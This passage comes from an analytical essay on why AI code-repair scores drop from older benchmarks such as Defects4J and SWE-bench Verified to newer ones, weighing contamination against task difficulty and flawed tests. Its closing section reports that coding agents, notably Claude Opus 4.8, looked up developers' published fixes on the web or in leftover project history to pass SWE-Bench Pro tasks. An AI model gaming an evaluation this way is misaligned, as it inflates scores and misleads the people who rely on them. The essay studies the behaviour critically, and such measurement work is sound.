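- Defects4J's maintainers had removed unrelated changes from the fixes, which sometimes leaves part of the solution in the faulty program. For the bug Closure-51, the developers' fix added a helper function called `isNegativeZero`, but the faulty version in Defects4J already contains it.
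- Defects4J may simply have more bugs of the kinds that the tools can repair.

They consider the first reason the most plausible, and the error rates support it. More than half of all attempts on Bugs.jar and Bears ended in an error, often because of mundane problems such as a command line that was too long. But errors don't seem to explain the whole gap. By a rough calculation, the tools succeeded in about 16% of the attempts that didn't end in an error on Defects4J, 7% on Bugs.jar and 6% on Bears. The success rate on Defects4J is still more than twice as high as on the other two, though the gap is smaller than when errors are included.

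So repair tools can do much better on Defects4J than on other real bugs without having memorised anything. The remaining advantage is larger, in relative terms, than the one RepairBench found for language models. This is good evidence against treating a drop from Defects4J to a newer benchmark as a measure of contamination.

It doesn't show that contamination is absent, and only some of the explanations apply to language models. Crashes caused by a tool's own set-up matter much less in RepairBench, which compiles the patches itself. The helper function in Closure-51 would also be less useful to a model that sees only the faulty function. Weak tests and the mix of bugs would still matter. When researchers checked test-passing patches from such tools by hand, they found that most were wrong, so part of the advantage may come from tests that accept bad patches more easily. RepairBench's results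 fit this explanation, because almost all of the drop was in patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix.

Tuning has a modern counterpart in agents, which developers may have adjusted to suit SWE-bench.

The main limitation is that GitBug-Java didn't exist in 2019. Defects4J may be easier than Bears and Bugs.jar without being easier than GitBug-Java.

### Recent bugs in simpler code

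New bugs can also be easier than old ones. In *From Guessing to Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 21 bugs that developers had fixed between September 2023 and December 2025 in jsoup, Commons Lang and Commons Compress, three projects that are also in Defects4J. They kept only bugs whose fix changed a single function and whose failure they could reproduce. They compared this set, called Recent-Java, with the single-function bugs in Defects4J.

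| Average per bug | Defects4J | Recent-Java |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the faulty function | 41.84 | 22.38 |
| Lines edited by the fix | 5.29 | 4.81 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 11.29 | 7.71 |
| Tests used to check a patch | 2,614 | 11,310 |

Fixes for the recent and older bugs are about equally long, but the functions containing the recent bugs are half as long and have fewer branches. The recent bugs also have more tests, which could make them harder to repair, though most tests in a large project have little to do with any one bug.

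The study's own repair system, TraceRepair, inserts logging statements into the program to record the values of variables. Several agents then propose patches and use these records to criticise each other's proposals. With GPT-3.5, which has a training cutoff of September 2021, TraceRepair repaired 10 of the 21 recent bugs (48%). GPT-3.5 alone repaired 4, and with ChatRepair it repaired 8.

On Defects4J, TraceRepair with GPT-3.5 correctly repaired 195 single-function bugs. The benchmark versions used contain 483 such bugs, and the researchers excluded some they couldn't reproduce, so the repair rate was at least 40%. On Recent-Java, it repaired 10 of 21 bugs, which shows no sign of a drop even though GPT-3.5 can't have seen the fixes. But with only 21 bugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. TraceRepair also received the exact faulty line for this Defects4J result,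 and the conditions for Recent-Java may have been different.

Wu, Wu and colleagues take the result as evidence that TraceRepair succeeds by reasoning about how the program runs and not by memorisation. The result shows that the system can repair bugs it has never seen, but the Defects4J score could still be contaminated, because the simpler functions could have made up for the loss of memorised fixes. As with GitBug-Java, the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but here the difference could hide an effect of contamination instead of being mistaken for it.

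The study also tested DeepSeek-Coder on the recent bugs, where it repaired 2 on its own and 6 with TraceRepair. These figures can't be compared with the Defects4J results, which came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much newer model.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

Some new benchmarks are harder because their makers chose difficult tasks. This helps distinguish between strong models, since a task that every model solves doesn't separate them. But it makes the benchmarks unsuitable for measuring how much less often models repair bugs because they haven't seen them before.

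The makers of *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less commonly tested programming languages, ran the model Qwen 3.8 27B three times on each candidate task. They dropped tasks that it solved every time, except where this would have left a language with fewer than 15. If a model has a chance *p*ᵢ of solving task *i* and the makers drop every task it solves three times out of three, its expected repair rate on the remaining tasks is:

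R(after selection) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ³) / Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ³)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its repair rate is 60% before selection and 43% afterwards. This 17-point drop is about as large as many of the reported gaps, even though the model's training data hasn't changed. Other models lose about as much if they do well on the same tasks as the model used for selection, and less if their strengths differ.

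For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, released in November 2026, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers write new tasks for codebases they knew, and forbade them to use any bug with a public fix. While writing each task, the engineer ran Claude Opus 5 on it five times. From the tasks that passed review, the researchers selected 100 for their difficulty to current frontier models. Many are requests for new behaviour, not bug reports. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, more than 100 times the median for Defects4J.

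Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, but the benchmark gives partial credit. The model earned full credit, the nearest equivalent to solving a SWE-bench task, in only 26.6% of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8.6%, whereas its predecessor, Fable 5, had solved 95.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The 86-point difference is almost no evidence for or against contamination, because the new benchmark's tasks are much larger and its makers chose them to be hard.

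A better comparison is with DeepSWE, another set of original tasks whose solutions never became part of the public projects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 72% there and 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, or 3.0% if only full credit counts. Vrdoljak and colleagues warn that the two benchmarks also differ in scoring and software, and that the model could have trained on DeepSWE tasks after their release. Still, a model's scores on two sets of newly written tasks can evidently differ by more than most gaps between old and new benchmarks.

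The removal of bugs that models had already repaired can't explain the drop on GitBug-Java, because Silva and colleagues discarded bugs for other reasons, such as unreliable tests. SWE-bench-Live didn't remove solved tasks either. If anything, its tasks could come from easier projects, since an agent has to install each project automatically before its tasks can be included.

### Comparing bugs of similar difficulty

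The most direct test would compare repair rates on old and new bugs matched for difficulty. Wu, He and colleagues come close with BenchChecker, but they compare seen and unseen fixes within SWE-bench Verified rather than old and new bugs.

BenchChecker first gives a model the beginnings of distinctive snippets that occur repeatedly in a project and checks how often the model completes them exactly. Many exact completions suggest that the project was in the training data. BenchChecker then checks whether the developers' fix was still part of the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If comparing the text doesn't settle this, it puts the code from that date into the faulty version and runs the tests. It counts a fix as seen if both checks are positive. This method worked well on three open models with known training data, with an AUROC of around 0.9.

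They applied it to the ten best submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. For eight of them, the same 326 fixes counted as seen and the other 174 as unseen. The table gives the average repair rates of those eight submissions, calculated from the published counts and grouped by how long reviewers thought the task would take a developer.

| Expected time | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Repair rate, seen | Repair rate, unseen |
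|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 137 | 57 | 87.6% | 81.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 170 | 91 | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 17 | 25 | 51.5% | 28.0% |
| Over 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 37.5% | 0% |
| All tasks | 326 | 174 | 77.3% | 67.7% |

The overall gap is 9.6 points, but the unseen group contains fewer of the quickest tasks and more of the long ones. Giving both groups the same mix of expected times as the whole benchmark reduces the gap to 5.2 points. Differences in difficulty therefore account for almost half of the apparent effect of exposure, even within a single benchmark.

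If the agents had solved the seen tasks at the unseen rate for each time group, their average score on SWE-bench Verified would have been about 3 points lower. That drop is much smaller than the usual gap between SWE-bench Verified and fresh issues. The estimate is also uncertain because, with 326 and 174 tasks, the adjusted gap of 5.2 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way and could be zero.

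Wu, He and colleagues emphasise that exposure matters more on harder tasks, where leaving out the seen fixes lowered every submission's repair rate by at least 20% of its original value. This fits Zhang and Stadie's finding that knowing the answers helped most on the hardest forecasting questions. But only 42 tasks were expected to take one to four hours, and the 23-point gap between seen and unseen fixes in that group has a margin of error of about 30 points.

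Some fixes in the unseen group were probably in the models' training data. In the first stage, every project was found in every closed model's training data, so the grouping depended only on whether the fix had survived in the project's code. A model could still have learned a replaced fix from an old commit, a pull request or a copy of the benchmark, which would make the measured effect too small. But developers may be more likely to rewrite a fix if the bug was tricky or the first repair was poor, in which case the unseen bugs are harder in ways that the time estimates miss.

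The effect also seems smaller for stronger models. Excluding the seen fixes lowered the overall repair rate by a relative 42.5% for a 2023 model and 5.2% for a 2025 model. Wu, He and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to better generalisation, but memorisation can also add less to the repair rate of a model that already solves most tasks.

A similar comparison between Defects4J and GitBug-Java would be straightforward, because RepairBench has already tested many models on both. Researchers could fit a logistic regression for the chance that model *m* repairs bug *i*:

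ln[ P / (1 − P) ] = *a*ₘ + *b* × newᵢ + *c*₁ × ln(lines changedᵢ) + *c*₂ × placesᵢ + *c*₃ × ln(function lengthᵢ)

Here *a*ₘ is the model's general ability, and newᵢ is 1 for a GitBug-Java bug and 0 for a Defects4J bug. If *b* is strongly negative without the three difficulty terms and close to zero with them, the measured differences in difficulty account for most of the drop. Any remaining effect in *b* would mix exposure with differences in the tests and difficulty that the measures miss. Making the measures comparable would first require counting changed lines the same way in both benchmarks.

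Comparing only bugs from the library jsoup, which supplies 93 to Defects4J and 29 to GitBug-Java, would keep the project the same. With so few bugs, however, the margin of error would be about 17 points, more than the drop RepairBench found for any of the seven models. Running the 2019 tools on GitBug-Java would be another useful check. If they also did much worse there than on Defects4J, without crashing more often, memorisation could not be the reason.

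## Faulty tests and looked-up fixes

Repair rates can differ between two benchmarks with equally hard bugs if one has stricter tests or lets an agent look up the published fixes. Differences in tests or access to fixes can also change how much contamination seems to matter.

### Tests that reject working fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that didn't use one particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

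The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. A user wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The developers' fix includes a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. If a patch has no function with that name, the import fails and none of the file's tests run, even if the patch works.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad. The developers' pull request repaired three faults in one mathematical function, but the task description covers only one. A model that repairs only that one fails the tests for the other two.

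The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3, a strong model, had trouble with. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests therefore can't be impossible to pass, though some may be strict about details that o3 happened to get right.

### The missing parameter in django-14725

In django-14725, a user wanted a way to stop Django's model formsets, which are groups of web forms for editing database records, from creating new records. The developers added a parameter called `edit_only`, and their tests use it in calls like this one:

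```python
modelformset_factory(Author, fields="__all__", edit_only=True)
```

Python raises an error when a call names a parameter the function doesn't have. A patch that did the same job with a parameter called `allow_new` would therefore fail before the tests checked any behaviour.

On this task, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django had introduced `edit_only`, worked out that the code it was given might be slightly older, and decided to add the parameter itself. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. A line in that public documentation contained the one detail the model was missing, so it didn't need to remember the patch. Searching the training data for the benchmark's fixes would not detect this kind of exposure.

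The example is a little less clear than it seems, because a model could have guessed the parameter's name from the phrase "edit only" in the issue text. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it knew the parameter, but it might have passed without that knowledge.

### Scores above the ceiling

The audit implies a rough ceiling for a model that solves every sound task and no flawed one. Of the 138 audited tasks, 59.4% is 82, so the ceiling is:

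(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

When OpenAI published the audit, the best score it cited was 80.9%, just under this ceiling. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 of the 500 tasks. At least 67 of those must be among the 82 tasks that OpenAI considers flawed, because there are only 418 others.

A score that far above the ceiling means that the model supplied many details the tasks didn't state, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed them, remembered them, or got them from fixes the agent looked up. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a stronger model may be able to solve the difficult ones by inferring unstated names from the conventions of the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have misjudged some tasks.

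### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. Among tasks classified from earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests.

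It flagged 117 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 23%. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of these, compared with 88% of the rest. At least some of the flagged tasks can be solved, because a submission that failed all of them could score at most 76.6%, and the best of the 30 scored 79.2%.

Strict tests also make some tasks look harder than they are. The models flagged 13% of the tasks that reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, but 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. This might help explain why Wu, He and colleagues found the largest advantage for seen fixes in the one-to-four-hour group, since a model that has memorized a fix can also reproduce the details its tests require.

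A low repair rate on flagged tasks doesn't show that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests to drop only the requirements that the description doesn't specify. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for the bug but had broken nothing else, and 61% passed the looser tests.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. This suggests that about half of the newly passing patches on flagged tasks had failed only because of unfair tests. Counting every newly passing patch would add 7 to 12 percentage points to each of the 30 submissions' scores, so the real loss from unfair tests may be nearer 3 to 6 points. This estimate is rough because five tasks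 produced most of the passes in the control.

In pylint-4661, the user who reported the issue wanted pylint to store its data in the standard Linux folder for program data, but the test requires the cache folder. All 30 submissions failed this test but passed a looser one.

Later models have solved some of the tasks that all 30 submissions failed. Aggarwal and Hu reran 745 patches from flagged tasks that none of the 30 had solved. Each submission has at most one patch per task, so these patches cover at least 25 tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it solved at least 10 of them. Better reasoning could explain some of these successes, but it would help little on a task like pylint-4661, where careful reading of the issue leads to the wrong folder.

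### SWE-Bench Pro has more flawed tasks

In its February announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed to be harder and less contaminated. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were found to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so some of those could be broken too.

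Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete fixes. Some task descriptions left out requirements, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space where the hidden test expected two.

Both reviews found that 23% to 25% of tasks were unfair to a good solver, which puts the ceiling on scores at 75% to 77%. This count leaves out tasks whose main problem was weak tests, because weak tests make a task easier to pass. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Subtracting these tasks as well would put the ceiling too low, at about 70%. The top public score had already reached 80.3%.

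SWE-Bench Pro isn't free of contamination either. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. He also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, which other researchers need to recalculate scores on only the sound tasks.

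Strict tests lower the scores on old and new benchmarks alike, so they contribute to a drop only if the new benchmark has more of them or if models remember the missing details of the old one. The first condition seems to hold for SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of its public tasks, compared with 23% of SWE-bench Verified. If flagged tasks lower the repair rate by as much in SWE-Bench Pro as they do in SWE-bench Verified, the larger share of them would cost a model:

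(0.353 − 0.234) × (88 − 31) ≈ 7 points

This is a small part of the 46-point gap between GPT-5's scores on the two benchmarks. It is probably an overestimate, because flagged tasks also tend to be harder in other ways.

The second condition makes contamination matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the tasks in each benchmark have overly strict tests, and that a model passes 30% of these tasks by guessing but 80% when its training data included the fix. If the training data included only the old benchmark's fixes, the model would score 10 points higher on that benchmark. Fairer tests would remove most of this gap without any change to the training data. Aggarwal and Hu suggest prompting models for the missing details, with and without access to the code, and comparing models with different release dates. That would help separate memorized details from those that models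 can infer.

### Names that the description leaves out

Missing names like `get_annotation` are the easiest of these flaws to study because researchers can supply them. The main experiment in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) used 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the fix and the tests share a new name. SWE-Bench Pro normally gives agents written requirements and interface descriptions. The researchers compared runs without such hints to runs with the shared names and runs that also gave each name's location and signature (how to call the function).

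| Model | No hints | Names only | Names, locations and signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 22.1% | 29.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.7% |

The full hints raised all three models' scores by 12 to 19 points, but each model attempted each task only once, and the results vary a lot. When the researchers also told GPT 5.6 Luna what each function should do, it scored only 57.4%. Either the extra text distracted the model or much of the 18-point gain was chance.

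The maintainers of the SWE-rebench leaderboard began supplying names and signatures for some tasks in February 2026, the same month that scores rose by 13 to 21 points. On 14 SWE-rebench tasks, such hints helped GPT 5.6 Luna solve two more and made no difference to the other two models. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to attribute most of the February rise to the hints.

Agents also leave out names that the description does include. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. Of the required names missing from their code, 44.1% were in the current stage's description and another 30.5% were in an earlier one. About a quarter were in neither, so a test that fails code over a missing name isn't necessarily unfair.

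### Weak tests and fixes in the issue text

Some tests accept wrong patches. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025) reviews 251 patches that passed every test. An agent using GPT-4 wrote them for SWE-bench tasks, and three developers compared each one with the reference fix. They judged 62 (24.70%) to be incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place. For another 84 (33.47%), the issue or its comments contained either the solution (57 patches) or a hint (27 patches).

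After removing both groups, Aleithan puts the agent's repair rate at 4.58% instead of 12.47%. This drop overstates the problem, because a patch that follows a suggestion in the issue can still be correct, and real bug reports often contain suggestions. The 12.47% also includes 35 patches that the reviewers excluded because the logs didn't confirm that they had passed. Without those 35, the rate is 10.9%, and removing only the 62 patches that the reviewers blamed on weak tests lowers it to 8.2%.

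Even some of those 62 may be correct. Aleithan counts one Django patch as wrong because it reverses the keys of a dictionary, while the reference fix reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, both normally produce the same keys in the same order. Other cases are more convincing, such as a patch that left out error handling for a missing event loop.

Aleithan also tested how much the revealed fixes had helped another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o. It had solved 94 issues, 64 of which contained a solution or a hint. With that text removed, it still solved 39 of the 64, so it seems to have needed the revealed fixes for at most 25 of its 94 successes. The true number is probably lower, because the agent might have failed some issues on a second attempt even with the original text, and because the edits removed descriptions of expected behaviour that the tests may require.

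The thesis then compares old and new issues. Aleithan collected 548 issues from after October 2023, the latest training cutoff among the tested models, and removed those that revealed the fix. AutoCodeRover's repair rate was 18.83% on the SWE-bench leaderboard and 3.83% on the new issues. But the first figure includes every patch that passed the tests, while the second includes only those reviewers also judged correct. Reviewers rejected about 68% of the passing patches from the four systems tested. At that rate, AutoCodeRover would have passed the tests on about 12% of the new issues, a drop of about 7 points instead of 15.

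The agent from the first review allows a fairer comparison, because reviewers checked its patches on both sets. Its rate of correct patches fell from 4.58% to 1.99%. This drop is probably too large to be chance, but it may not be due to contamination alone. The new set has no Django issues, whereas nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. On the other hand, the old rate is too low by comparison, because it counts as failures the patches for issues that revealed the fix, while the new set leaves such issues out.

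Weak tests could hide part of the effect of contamination. On the old issues that didn't reveal the fix, reviewers rejected 62 of 167 passing patches, or 37%, compared with about 68% on the new ones. The new tests may be weaker, or models may write more patches that pass but are wrong when the fix wasn't in their training data. Either way, counting passing patches would understate the drop in correct repairs.

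METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge many of the agent patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. This finding doesn't directly measure how weak the tests are, because maintainers can also reject a correct patch for reasons such as style.

### Fixes that agents look up

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), a post by the coding company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the developers' published fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in later project history left in the test environment. Cursor identified these cases by having a model review 731 runs without telling it which had passed.

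Cursor then removed the history, blocked internet access except for installing packages, and ran the models again.

| Model | Benchmark | Access open | Access closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
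| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each benchmark, and GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, matched GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual when access was open but scored nearly four points lower when it was closed.

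A model may retrieve a fix for a bug it could have repaired without it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, and it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passing runs, which account for about 55 points of that score. Closing access to the fixes lowered the score by only 14 points. If the other runs were unaffected, the model could still solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved the fix.

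Looking up a fix also reveals any names or values that the tests require but the description omits. Some of the 14 lost points may therefore come from tasks that are unfair without the published fix. Claude Opus 4.8's closed-access score of 73.0% is just under the ceiling of 75% to 77% that OpenAI's audit implies. That could be a coincidence, and the score may still include fixes that the model remembered from training.

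Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but the largest drop it reported was for its own model. Blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to find the fix more often when told to work without stopping.

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had also found models copying fixes from project history. According to The Decoder, the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding agent index in mid-June. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. This fits Cursor's finding that GPT models gained less from open access, although the new tasks may also have suited GPT-5.5 better.

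Agents can still look up fixes when a benchmark uses bugs from after the model's training cutoff. Benchmark builders need the developers' fix to check the tests, so it must exist before any agent attempts the task, and for open-source projects it is normally public.

If agents can look up the fixes for fresh issues, they will score too high on them, which makes the drop from an old benchmark look smaller and can hide contamination. If agents can look up fixes only for the old benchmark, or can find them more easily because more copies exist, the drop will look larger than the effect of training exposure. Private code and newly written tasks have no public fix to find, so scores on them may be lower partly because agents can't look up the answer.

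Looked-up fixes probably don't explain the results of the SchrodingerRepo experiment, which disguised whole projects. The new names would have made published fixes harder to find for both old and fresh issues, but GPT-5.4-mini solved just as many fresh issues with the disguise as without it.
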